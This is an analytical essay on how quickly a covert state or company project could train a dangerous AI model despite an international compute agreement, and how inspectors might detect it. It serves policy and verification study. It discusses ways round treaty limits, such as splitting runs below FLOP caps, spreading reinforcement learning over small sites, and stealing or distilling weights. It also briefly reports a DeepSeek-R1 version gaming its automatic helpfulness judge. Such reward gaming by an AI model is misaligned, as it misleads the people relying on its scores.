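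Publishing everything is safer if permitted models improve mainly because companies use more chips, since a covert project can't copy that increase. If most of the improvement came from published algorithms, every permitted advance would also shorten the covert project's training run.

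## How an existing checkpoint shortens the work

A covert project that has a checkpoint of a capable model can start training from it instead of from random weights. Someone else has already done most or all of the pretraining, so the project only has to do the remaining training needed to produce a dangerous model.

### The time a checkpoint saves

Suppose a checkpoint supplies a share $f$ of the computation that a dangerous model takes. The training time left is

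$$T_{\text{left}} = (1-f)\,\frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

For the reference run, this gives:

| Share supplied by the checkpoint | Training time on 100,000 H100e | Training time on 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146 days | 4 years |
| 50% | 73 days | 2 years |
| 90% | 15 days | 146 days, or about 5 months |
| 95% | 7 days | 73 days |

If the checkpoint supplies 90% of the training and assembling the cluster takes 120 days, the warning window falls from 266 days to 135, nearly all of which is assembly time.

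The project could instead accept 146 days of training and build a cluster a tenth the size. That cluster would draw about 7 megawatts rather than 70, and the country would have far fewer chips to hide. If the main concern is avoiding discovery, this is probably the better use of a checkpoint.

The 15-day estimate is somewhat low. Much of the remaining work would be reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently and has to wait for the model's attempts to finish. If utilisation fell from 40% to 10%, the work would take 59 days instead of 15.

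### Where the weights could come from

The easiest source of a checkpoint is an openly released model. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, has about a trillion weights. Stored at two bytes each, they take up about 2 terabytes, so a copy fits on one drive. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 1.2% of the reference run. If only the number of operations mattered, starting from Kimi K2.5 would save less than two days.

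But the checkpoint is worth much more than its number of operations suggests. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and xAI's Grok 4, which is six months older, scores 147.4. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the two are about equal. Grok 4's estimated training computation, which Epoch AI labels speculative, matches the reference run and is 86 times that of Kimi K2.5. A project that needs only a model at Grok 4's level can therefore download Kimi K2.5 and skip the whole reference run. A project that needs a better model still has to train, and $f$ depends on how much better the model must be.

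A state or company could also keep its own models from before the agreement. These would often be better than any public model, because the leading American companies don't release the weights of their best models. If the agreement interrupted a company 90% of the way through a run, the company would have a checkpoint of the model it had planned, and the data and code to finish it. This is the most realistic way to shorten the run from 146 days to 15, because the company would only have to keep an undeclared copy.

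Theft would give a project similar weights but probably less of the data and code that produced them. The owner still has its copy, so it may not notice the theft. Thieves working over a network have to transfer terabytes without setting off an alarm, whereas an employee with the right access could carry the weights out on a drive.

### How far public models trail the frontier

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate, from October 2025, put the lag at around three months, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject.

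*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) reports a similar result from a different index. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had reached 60 by then, so an open model can be only a few months behind by this measure and still be much less capable than the best closed one.

The gap between open and closed models seems to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, and had measured six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest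 closed American models. These longer gaps are the relevant ones for an agreement concerned mainly with hacking.

A rough calculation converts the lag into training time. Frontier training computation has grown about 5x a year. If better algorithms add another 3x to 10x, a frontier model has 15 to 50 times as much effective computation as one from a year earlier. Over four months, the increase is 2.5x to 3.7x, so an open model four months behind would have 27% to 41% of the frontier model's effective computation. If the dangerous model were at the frontier and took the full 146-day reference run to train, a project starting from the open model would need 87 to 107 days. With a lag of six and a half months, it would need 113 to 129 days.

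A checkpoint would have to be only 10 to 14 days behind the dangerous model to supply 90% of the work. Public weights alone are therefore unlikely to cut the training time to 15 days if only a frontier model is dangerous. The calculation assumes that a project can build on someone else's checkpoint as efficiently as the original developer, so it may still overstate how much time a checkpoint saves.

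If a model less capable than the frontier can be dangerous, public weights might need no further training. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. If the model already has the dangerous ability and only refuses to use it, nearly all of the work is done before the covert cluster starts.

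Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves. If they are, public models will fall further behind the best ones, and developers' unreleased models will matter more as starting points.

### What further training has cost

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek used its own checkpoint, so the case shows what further training requires but not how well it works on another developer's model.

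DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero. The model attempted each question 16 times. A program checked its mathematics answers against the known results and ran its code on test cases. Training then made attempts that scored above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples of reasoning. After 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then trained R1 itself, with some worked examples and a wider range of tasks, in about 80 more hours on the same chips.

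Including data preparation, this took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Training DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, according to DeepSeek's report, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). R1's additional training was thus about 5% of the total. DeepSeek's figures exclude its preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Competition mathematics is also unusually easy to score automatically.

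Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has twice trained another developer's open model further. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it started from Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining on data that was mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that closely imitated real use. These are the scores before and after:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
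|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

Cursor ran all of these tests with its own software. Composer 2 came close to GPT-5.4, then one of OpenAI's best models, so a company without its own frontier base model got near the frontier in one field. The gain was largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which most resembles the training tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 hardly improved on the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5.

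Composer 2 took much more additional training than R1 did. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Lee Robinson of Cursor as writing that only about a quarter of the computation spent on the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a different claim. Cursor then built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, from the same Kimi checkpoint, and says that 85% of the model's computation went into additional training and reinforcement learning.

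Combined with Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, these shares give a rough size for Cursor's training. The last column shows how long the same number of operations would take on 100,000 H100e, at the reference run's utilisation for the two Composer models and at DeepSeek's own for R1:

| Model | Computation in the checkpoint | Further training | Share of the total | Time on 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
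| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.788 million chip-hours | 147,000 chip-hours | 5% | 1.5 hours |
| Composer 2 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | About $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | About 75% | 5 days |
| Composer 2.5 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | About $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 85% | 10 days |

In practice, nobody could train R1 in 1.5 hours. R1-Zero alone took 650 rounds of attempts, which had to run one after another and lasted about 18 minutes each on DeepSeek's cluster. The Composer figures are more informative, and suggest that a covert cluster of 100,000 H100e could match Cursor's further training in one or two weeks, or in two to three months with a tenth of the chips.

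Post-training is also getting cheaper for some tasks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a model that searches for information and writes research reports. The model's reinforcement learning took 750 chip-hours on eight Nvidia A100s, or about four days. The whole project cost about $1,700, compared with over $30,000 for an earlier system, DR Tulu. *DEEPRUBRIC* attributes most of the saving to more detailed scoring of each attempt, which cut training from 1,900 steps to 140. Both projects are tiny, but a covert developer could also use more detailed scoring.

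### If post-training takes a larger share

A pretrained base model saves less time when post-training takes a larger share of the computation. If post-training took 5% of the reference run's computation, as it did for R1, a project with the right base model would need 7 days on 100,000 H100e. The project would need 73 days if post-training took half of the computation, and 124 days if it took the same share as it did for Composer 2.5.

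Comparable figures for the leading closed models are hard to find, so nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which case is closest to theirs. The change from R1's 5% to Composer 2.5's 85% isn't a trend, because DeepSeek had to pay for both pretraining and later training, whereas Cursor got its base model free and could spend its whole budget on later training. Cursor's share also includes continued pretraining. Still, it shows that a developer can find it worthwhile to spend several times as much on later training as went into the base model.

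If post-training made up a larger share of training, base models would lose value but finished models would not, because a project that kept or stole a finished model's weights would have the results of both pretraining and post-training. Moonshot, for example, post-trained Kimi K2.5 before releasing it, so a project could use those weights as they are.

The checkpoint's size may also limit how much work it saves. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's, the run will use about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, not far below the reference run. A developer wants a model with more weights for a run of that size, so a small checkpoint is a less useful starting point. It can still help, since Meituan started LongCat-Flash from a model half its size. But Cursor's choice suggests that a project aiming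 well beyond the frontier might save little work by starting from public weights.

### Whether post-training creates new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it does only the latter, a project whose checkpoint lacks some necessary knowledge or skill has to go back to pretraining, which takes longer.

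A common test is to let the model attempt a task $K$ times and count a success if any attempt works. Reinforcement learning that only makes known solutions more likely should raise the average score but leave this best-of-$K$ score flat. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* refers to a growing number of studies that find roughly this pattern, sometimes with less variety in the model's answers. In Cursor's own training, both scores on tasks kept out of the training data rose throughout. Cursor concludes that its model learned to solve a wider range of problems.

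That conclusion goes further than the test allows. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, its best-of-$K$ score is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

Suppose the base model solves a task once in a thousand attempts. With 16 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of solving the task at least once. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per attempt, $p$, to 10%, that chance rises to 81%. But the base model would already have had a 99% chance with 5,000 attempts. A best-of-$K$ score can therefore rise even if training added no new ability and only made a rare solution common.

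R1-Zero's behaviour is just as hard to interpret. It began checking its own work without seeing worked examples in this stage of training. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" was almost absent at first but became common after about 8,000 steps. This could be a new skill, or a habit that the base model had picked up from people's writing but rarely used.

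Cursor has better evidence that the base model matters. It continued pretraining a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning scored higher after it. So a project that started from weak weights would probably end up with a weaker model, even if it copied the rest of a stronger developer's method.

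The disagreement matters less for the length of the warning than it seems to. Greater reliability can be enough to make a model dangerous. A model that gets each step of a 20-step attack right 70% of the time completes the attack less than once in a thousand tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Post-training could produce this change without teaching the model anything new. But if the danger depends on specialised knowledge that the base model never learned, reinforcement learning is much less likely to supply it, and the project would need continued pretraining on data that contains it.

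Further training can also stop helping. In *DeepSeek-R1*, one version of the model learned to get higher scores from the automatic judge of its helpfulness while its programming got worse. *DEEPRUBRIC* reports that training longer on the same 9,000 examples brought no gain and sometimes made the results worse, so the team doubled the number of examples. A checkpoint saves computation, but the project still needs tasks that are hard enough and a reliable way to score them.

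### Distillation from a stronger model

A project that can't get a model's weights may be able to use that model's outputs for distillation. By training an open checkpoint on them, it could avoid pretraining and part of the search for good post-training data.

DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, most of them from R1's own development, to train six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They did better than the versions that their original developers had tuned to follow instructions. The largest has 70 billion weights. Even if every example had been the maximum length of 32,768 tokens and the training had passed over the data three times, the computation would have been at most

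$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (8 \times 10^{5} \times 32{,}768 \times 3) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

A cluster of 1,000 H100e at 40% utilisation could do this in about 23 hours. The real figure must be lower, because most examples would have been shorter than the maximum.

Anthropic says that Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, and that this is one of the main reasons they have stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic competes with these companies and is arguing for stricter controls on them, so it has an interest in crediting distillation with much of their progress. It doesn't say how much of that progress would disappear without distillation. Anthropic also thinks distillation still requires a minimum amount of computing power, which gives chip controls some effect.

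How much time a covert project could save depends on which models other people are running. MIRI's draft keeps existing AI available, so a covert project could still collect outputs, but only from models that the agreement allows. Plan A lets permitted models improve for years, so a covert project with access to them could train on outputs from steadily better models. If the permitted models were close to the danger threshold, the project's own model would have little left to learn beyond what it got from those outputs.

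Companies can limit the number of outputs per customer, look for suspicious patterns and share what they find. Anthropic wants the law to state clearly that such large-scale collection of outputs is illegal and wants American companies to exchange information about it. These measures would slow the collection, but an attacker can spread requests over many accounts and make them look like ordinary use. A government could also collect outputs from a model that its own companies were legally running.

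### Limits on further training

Scher and colleagues set a lower cap of $10^{23}$ FLOP for further training of existing models. This cap would clearly rule out training on Cursor's scale, since Composer 2 used about 170 times that much compute and Composer 2.5 about 330 times.

R1 is much closer to the limit. At 40% utilisation, its 147,000 chip-hours amount to about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. At 20%, which may be more realistic for reinforcement learning, they almost exactly equal the limit. A project could therefore legally do nearly all of R1's additional training, if inspectors approved it. The same amount of training would probably improve a recent model less, because its developer has already done a lot of post-training.

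A lower limit is also harder to enforce, because a small cluster can reach it quickly. Under the drafters' assumptions, a cluster of 100 H100e would reach $10^{23}$ FLOP in 12 days, but the draft's fifth article gives parties 120 days to register a cluster of that size. Even the largest cluster that anyone may keep unmonitored, 16 H100e, could reach the limit in 73 days, or 183 under the reference run's assumptions.

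The draft defines the limit for a single run. A project could therefore stop just below the limit, save the weights and start a new run from them, unless inspectors add up all the training those weights have received. The rules would also need to state whether operations used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning count as training. If those operations don't count, a project could do much of its work outside the limit.

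Scher and colleagues worry that a future method could make much better use of a small amount of further training. Their draft allows only methods on an approved list in runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP, so an inspector who found an unlisted method would have reason to stop the run. Inspectors can't enforce the list at clusters they haven't found.

Reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining to spread over several sites, which makes it harder to find. During Composer 2's training, separate clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts at tasks that the model learned from. After each training step, they fetched the changes to the weights from ordinary cloud storage. For a model with a trillion weights, the changes were only a few gigabytes, so these clusters needed no direct link to the training cluster. The draft's definition of a cluster covers chips that work together over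 a network, so this arrangement would still be illegal. But inspectors looking for one 70-megawatt site might miss ten smaller ones, since each could pass as an ordinary data centre running a permitted model.

### Custody of weights and security against theft

An agreement could also require developers to keep unreleased weights in monitored facilities and to declare every copy, including checkpoints from unfinished runs. This would be most useful against a company that had stopped partway through training, because its checkpoint could save a covert project months. Inspectors could compare the declared models with records of past runs and ask about any that were missing. They couldn't prove that nobody had made another copy, though, because a drive can stay hidden in a safe for years without the power and cooling that a hidden chip needs to be useful.

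Custody is especially difficult for models in use. A company that serves a model to millions of customers has to load the weights onto many machines, sometimes in other companies' data centres. Cursor relied on an outside firm, Fireworks AI, to run its model during training, so copies of the weights regularly left the training cluster. A party that deleted its best models would avoid this problem but lose the benefits of using them, and the other parties would still have to trust that it had deleted every copy.

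Developers can make theft harder by encrypting the weights when they are not in use, giving few people access to them, requiring two people to approve any copy and restricting how much data can leave the building. These measures work best against outsiders and employees acting alone. They offer little protection if a government orders its own company to hand over a model, and the company's security staff might then be helping to hide the copy. MIRI's draft creates another risk because inspectors can request checkpoints from monitored runs and must then protect them, though it forbids inspectors to take storage devices out of the training facility.

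None of these controls can recall weights that are already public. An agreement can only stop developers from releasing better ones, and governments have done little to prevent such releases. The White House's voluntary framework, under which officials review certain closed models for hacking risks, reportedly doesn't cover open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Supporters of open release argue that defenders benefit too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A critic quoted in the same article replies that attackers adapt much faster than defenders such as hospitals.

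If governments do want to stop such releases, delay could give later covert projects a larger head start. At the growth rates used above, the best public checkpoint represents 25% to 39% more effective computation with each month of delay, and every later covert project could start from it.

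## What a covert project needs besides the final training run

A developer does a lot of computing before the final training run. It tests ideas on small models, abandons runs that go wrong, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. If a covert project has to do this work on its hidden cluster, there is more time for warning. How much more depends mainly on whether the project is copying an existing model or trying to build one better than any that exists.

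### How AI companies divide their computing

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing spending in 2024. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI had shown investors, put spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models, and $1 billion for research computing. The last figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released over roughly the same period cost only about $500 million.

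Most of that probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes that its final run took between 90 and 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, so the reference run is near the upper end of what OpenAI may have done in 2024. The estimate counts OpenAI's preparatory runs ("derisking runs") as research. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year are projections.

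Newer figures come from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those disclosures with the estimated cost of each company's final runs:

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
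|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax share is the least certain, because about 40% of its final-run spending is a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes the experiments for those models. Z.ai's spending figure covers only computing it bought from others, so its true share is probably a little below 12.3%.

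Denain and Wu warn that these are shares of spending, not of computing operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them. But spending is arguably the better measure for the warning window, because chips sitting idle between experiments are still unavailable for the final run.

The final run can even shrink while development gets more expensive. GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop, including experiments. OpenAI's spending on research and development computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

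### From shares to days

Suppose the other work takes $e$ times as much chip time as the final run. If the project does all of it on the same cluster, the total is

$$T_{\text{total}} = (1+e)\,T_{\text{run}}$$

For the reference run, this gives:

| Other work, relative to the final run | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146 days | 29 days |
| 0.25 times | 183 days | 37 days |
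| 1 time | 293 days | 59 days |
| 3.4 times, as at MiniMax | 1.8 years | 129 days |
| 7.1 times, as at Z.ai | 3.3 years | 238 days |
| 9.4 times, as at OpenAI | 4.2 years | 305 days |

The figures in the last three rows are probably much too high for a project that wants one dangerous model. OpenAI's $5 billion paid for work on chat models, reasoning models and a video generator, and for research that may only benefit later models. The companies' ratios, like the length of commercial runs, reflect their choices rather than the minimum possible.

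A bottom-up estimate is smaller. Even a project that trusts its methods has reason to test them at large scale. On 100,000 H100e, a trial at 1% of the reference run's size takes a day and a half, and one at 5% takes about a week. Ten of the smaller trials and three of the larger ones would take 37 days, which is the second row of the table. Even the smaller trials use $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, five times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so the project would have to hide them. It could do most of its earlier experiments openly, because the draft doesn't require oversight of runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP.

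Runs also fail. If an attempt fails with probability $f$, and the engineers notice after a share $w$ of the planned time, failures add on average

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\,w\,T_{\text{run}}$$

If a run has a 30% chance of failing and the failure is noticed halfway through, the expected loss is 31 days on the reference cluster. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would usually save part of that time. These probabilities are invented, because developers rarely say how many large runs they abandon.

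Preparing data and practice tasks takes mostly people and time. A practice task for reinforcement learning needs a problem, an environment in which the model can work on it, and a reliable way to score the result. A developer may want many thousands of these tasks. A patient project would prepare both the data and the tasks before it assembled any chips, so they may add no warning time. Generating data with a model does take chips, but the project could use the first ones it installs while the rest are still arriving.

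Testing adds less time, because the project can evaluate checkpoints on a few spare chips while training continues. It may still want to check that the model can do what it was built for, and a task meant to take an AI system several weeks can't be tested in an afternoon. A government that planned to rely on the model against an adversary would presumably test it carefully, but the adversary's planners shouldn't count on that.

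### Reproducing a known model

A project that only wants to match an existing model can skip most of the exploration. Denain and Wu list several ways a follower learns from the leader. The follower can pick up ideas from publications and rumours, train on the leader's outputs, or study how the leader's model behaves. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because the follower then knows where to concentrate.

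If copying saved a lot of computing, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax seems to do so, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which, if true, would fit this explanation. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and it covers only three companies, with wide error bars. It also doesn't show how much computing a pure copy needs, because both Chinese companies were trying to develop their own methods and products.

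A covert project needs the least besides the final training run when it repeats an earlier run. A government that can give orders to the company that trained the original model gets the code, the data, the settings and the record of what went wrong. Its $e$ is close to zero, so the project would take little more than the reference run's 146 days, and a saved checkpoint would shorten that time. Inspectors should assume that a covert project can repeat the training of any model that a company in the suspected country has already trained.

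An outsider without the recipe would need more computation. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that every frontier company regularly discovers improvements that have the same effect as multiplying its computing power. Many are worth about 1.2x, some about 2x and a few about 10x. If a project lacked ten of the small ones and their effects multiplied, it would need $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ times the computation, and the reference run would take two and a half years. The project would have to steal the improvements, rediscover them through experiments or do without them.

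Public models lag only a short time behind the frontier, which suggests that this disadvantage has not lasted long in practice. But that lag was observed while many companies were training large models and some were releasing the weights. An agreement that stopped them would also stop most of the copying that could help a covert project.

### Passing the frontier

If no existing model has the dangerous capability, the project has no recipe to copy and no stronger model to distil from, and it can't know in advance how much computation it needs. Developers usually work up to such a capability through several generations of models, because they can use each one to predict how the next will behave and to help produce the next one's training data.

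The earlier generations take fairly little computation compared with the final run. Suppose that with today's methods the dangerous model takes 25 times the computation of the reference run, and that the project works up to it in three runs, each using five times the computation of the one before. On 100,000 H100e, the runs last 146 days, two years and ten years, so the first two add only 24% to the time the last one takes. The difficulty is the length of the final run, since no sensible project would spend ten years on a single run with outdated methods.

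It would do better to wait or do research first, and then train with improved algorithms. If algorithms improve by a factor of $a$ each year until the final run begins, the best length for that run is $1/\ln a$ years, by the same reasoning as for companies. The soonest finish is then

$$\frac{1 + \ln(10 \ln a)}{\ln a} \text{ years}$$

This is 3.1 years if algorithms improve 3x a year and 5.9 years if they improve 1.5x a year, so the rate at which new algorithms reach the project matters far more than the number of generations it trains. A project that can read everyone else's research gets the faster rate without running its own experiments, whereas one that works alone has to run experiments on its own few chips to make progress.

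### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed attempt to quantify this second kind of project. The branch of its Plan A scenario about a Chinese covert project assumes that the project has about 500,000 H100e. At the start of 2029, the world has about 200 million, and about half of those are used for AI research and development, according to the AI Futures Project's replies to readers. The covert project therefore has about 0.5% of the world's AI research computing.

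One reader worked out from the branch that the project would reach the level of top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The authors did not dispute those dates in their reply. The dates are consistent with Scott Alexander's summary of Plan A, in which a covert project takes more than a decade.

The prediction depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2040, published a list of further work the day after it came out. In the list, he gives the group's best guess that the final climb to superintelligence would take 6 times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

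The reasoning behind the number is fairly simple. Cutting all chips to a tenth makes training ten times slower. Research slows by less, because researchers can choose their experiments more carefully. Let $k$ be the cut in chips and $r$ the resulting cut in research effort. Let $\beta$ measure how quickly new algorithmic improvements get harder to find. If training and algorithms settle into growing at the same rate, the slowdown is

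$$k^{\beta/(1+\beta)} \times r^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If improvements stay about as easy to find, $\beta$ is near zero and the slowdown is only $r$. If they get harder to find very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor $k$. The group estimated the value of chips for research partly by asking AI researchers, and at one point it assumed that ten times the chips for experiments multiplied research effort by about 2.5. The slowdown from a tenfold cut would then be between 2.5 and 10, and 6 is plausible.

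Applying the rule repeatedly roughly reproduces the scenario's dates. If a leading company has 15 million H100e, it has 30 times as many as the covert project. A thirtyfold cut is about one and a half tenfold cuts, so the covert project progresses about 14 times more slowly. In the scenario without a deal, superintelligence arrives about a year after Plan A would have paused. The covert project would need about 14 years to do that year of work, from 2030 to 2044. Using the ends of the group's interval gives a range of 6 to 22 years.

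This calculation applies the rule to a larger cut than Larsen describes, and the company's size is only an example, but it shows how strongly the time depends on the number of hidden chips. The group's median estimate is that a covert project could divert about 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for the chance that someone discovers the project. That is a tenth of the example company's compute, which reduces the time from 14 years to 6.

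### Objections to the estimate

The reader who worked out the dates also asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies would have done in one, when Plan A makes nearly all new algorithms public. The authors answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and a covert project has very little of it. They added that the amount of algorithmic progress that leaks is a real concern, and one of the main reasons Plan A lets AI improve through more chips and tries to hold back better algorithms.

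The first half of the answer is convincing, but the second half relies on governments being able to hold back algorithmic progress. Plan A's rules would steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as large libraries of practice tasks, software designed for particular chips, and methods that only work in very large runs. Romeo Dean, another author, reportedly agreed on a podcast that publishing everything would not discourage research enough by itself, and that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing it.

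One commenter doubted that regulators could contain new training techniques. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. European and American companies would probably copy the technique before an understaffed American agency got anywhere in talks with Indian regulators. He expected such rules to slow progress by a factor of two at most. Another commenter thought the plan did nothing to slow research that might find a far more efficient algorithm. Someone replied that this was overstated, because the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. If researchers did find such an algorithm, a covert project could train a dangerous model despite the shortage of chips, and the estimate of warning time would no longer hold.

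Under Plan A, the participating governments decide which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, and the forbidden ones accumulate in public. Tom Davidson argues in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that a party that broke the deal could gain a large advantage almost at once by using them. His main worry is open defection, which Plan A tries to deter by letting each side threaten the other's data centres. But a hidden cluster could also use the forbidden algorithms, and no one could target it without knowing where it was. The algorithms that inspectors keep out of permitted models would then be the most valuable ones for a covert project.

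The same reader also asked why the covert project would still be working up to the level of top human experts in 2043, when permitted models that good are already everywhere. The project could steal the weights of a permitted model or distil one, and would then only need to get from that level to a dangerous one. Larsen lists both routes as needing more research. He says the scenario partly depends on the two countries eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent the theft of weights.

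Other factors would slow the project. A commenter pointed out that most chips probably break after about five years of use, and that a covert project may not be able to replace them. If chips fail at a constant rate and last five years on average, only 6% still work after 14 years, and in that time the cluster does less work than it would in five years with every chip working. The group's model also represents all progress as one continuous training run. A real project would sometimes have to start again with a new design, which takes much longer when chips are scarce.

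A covert project's value also depends on what AI everyone else has. In a discussion of a stricter plan, under which countries would dismantle the chip industry, one of the authors replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A because permitted AI keeps improving. If AI development had stopped elsewhere, the same chips might matter a great deal. By 2040 their owner could have made algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and be a few years away from automating AI research.

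Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty". The estimate of more than a decade therefore seems too fragile to treat as guaranteed warning time. Three times as many chips, a few published breakthroughs or one stolen model could each cut years from it. The estimate better supports the weaker claim that a project with few chips, trying to pass the frontier without outside help, would take much longer than its final training run.

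### AI systems that do the research

The extra work takes less time if AI systems can do it. Anthropic reported that, by its own measurement, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic also found no sustained 2x acceleration.

These two findings are easy to reconcile. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole would go only

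$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. For a doubling, AI systems would have to take over half the work at no cost in time, and the other half must not get any slower. Experiments would also still take as long as before. The 26% is a company's rating of its own product, so it is weak evidence about how much another developer could automate, and weaker still for a covert project that may not have access to the best models.

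Automating research might help a covert project stay hidden, as well as speed up its work as it would a company's. A secret programme has trouble recruiting enough researchers without anyone noticing, because their colleagues may wonder where they have gone. If AI systems did some of the research, the project could recruit fewer people, which would also leave fewer who might talk.

But they need chips. Every chip that runs an AI researcher is one that can't run an experiment, and a covert project is short of exactly these. Suppose a project with 100,000 H100e gives a fifth of them to AI researchers until the final run starts, and that better choices halve the experiments it needs:

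| Other work without AI researchers | Total without them | Total with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time the final run | 293 days | 238 days |
| 9.4 times the final run | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |

The saving is under two months in the first case and about 17 months in the second. The AI researchers don't shorten the final run in either case unless they also find a more efficient way to train. Automation could therefore shorten the long estimates for passing the frontier much more than the short ones for reproducing a known model.

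It is unclear whether AI researchers could halve the number of experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, once AI systems do most of the thinking, progress depends almost entirely on how many experiments the chips can run. A project with few chips would then gain little from more ideas. If AI systems were much better than people at predicting results without running the experiment, a shortage of chips would slow the project less.

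The AI Futures Project considers covert projects much more worrying if a deal begins after AI systems have automated the programming side of AI research. In its scenario, the deal begins about a year before that. A state that signed after the automation could keep a copy of such a system and run it on its hidden chips from the first day.

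## Whether the window leaves time to detect and respond

The warning is useful only if the other parties find the covert project early enough to act before its model is ready. A long training run gives them more chances to detect the project, but a small cluster produces fewer signs for them to detect.

### What a cluster reveals over time

Some evidence of a covert cluster exists before the cluster is built. If a state declares fewer chips than sales records suggest it owns, inspectors have reason to ask where the rest went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If those chips were all H100s, a cluster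 that used all of them would be ten times the size of the reference cluster.

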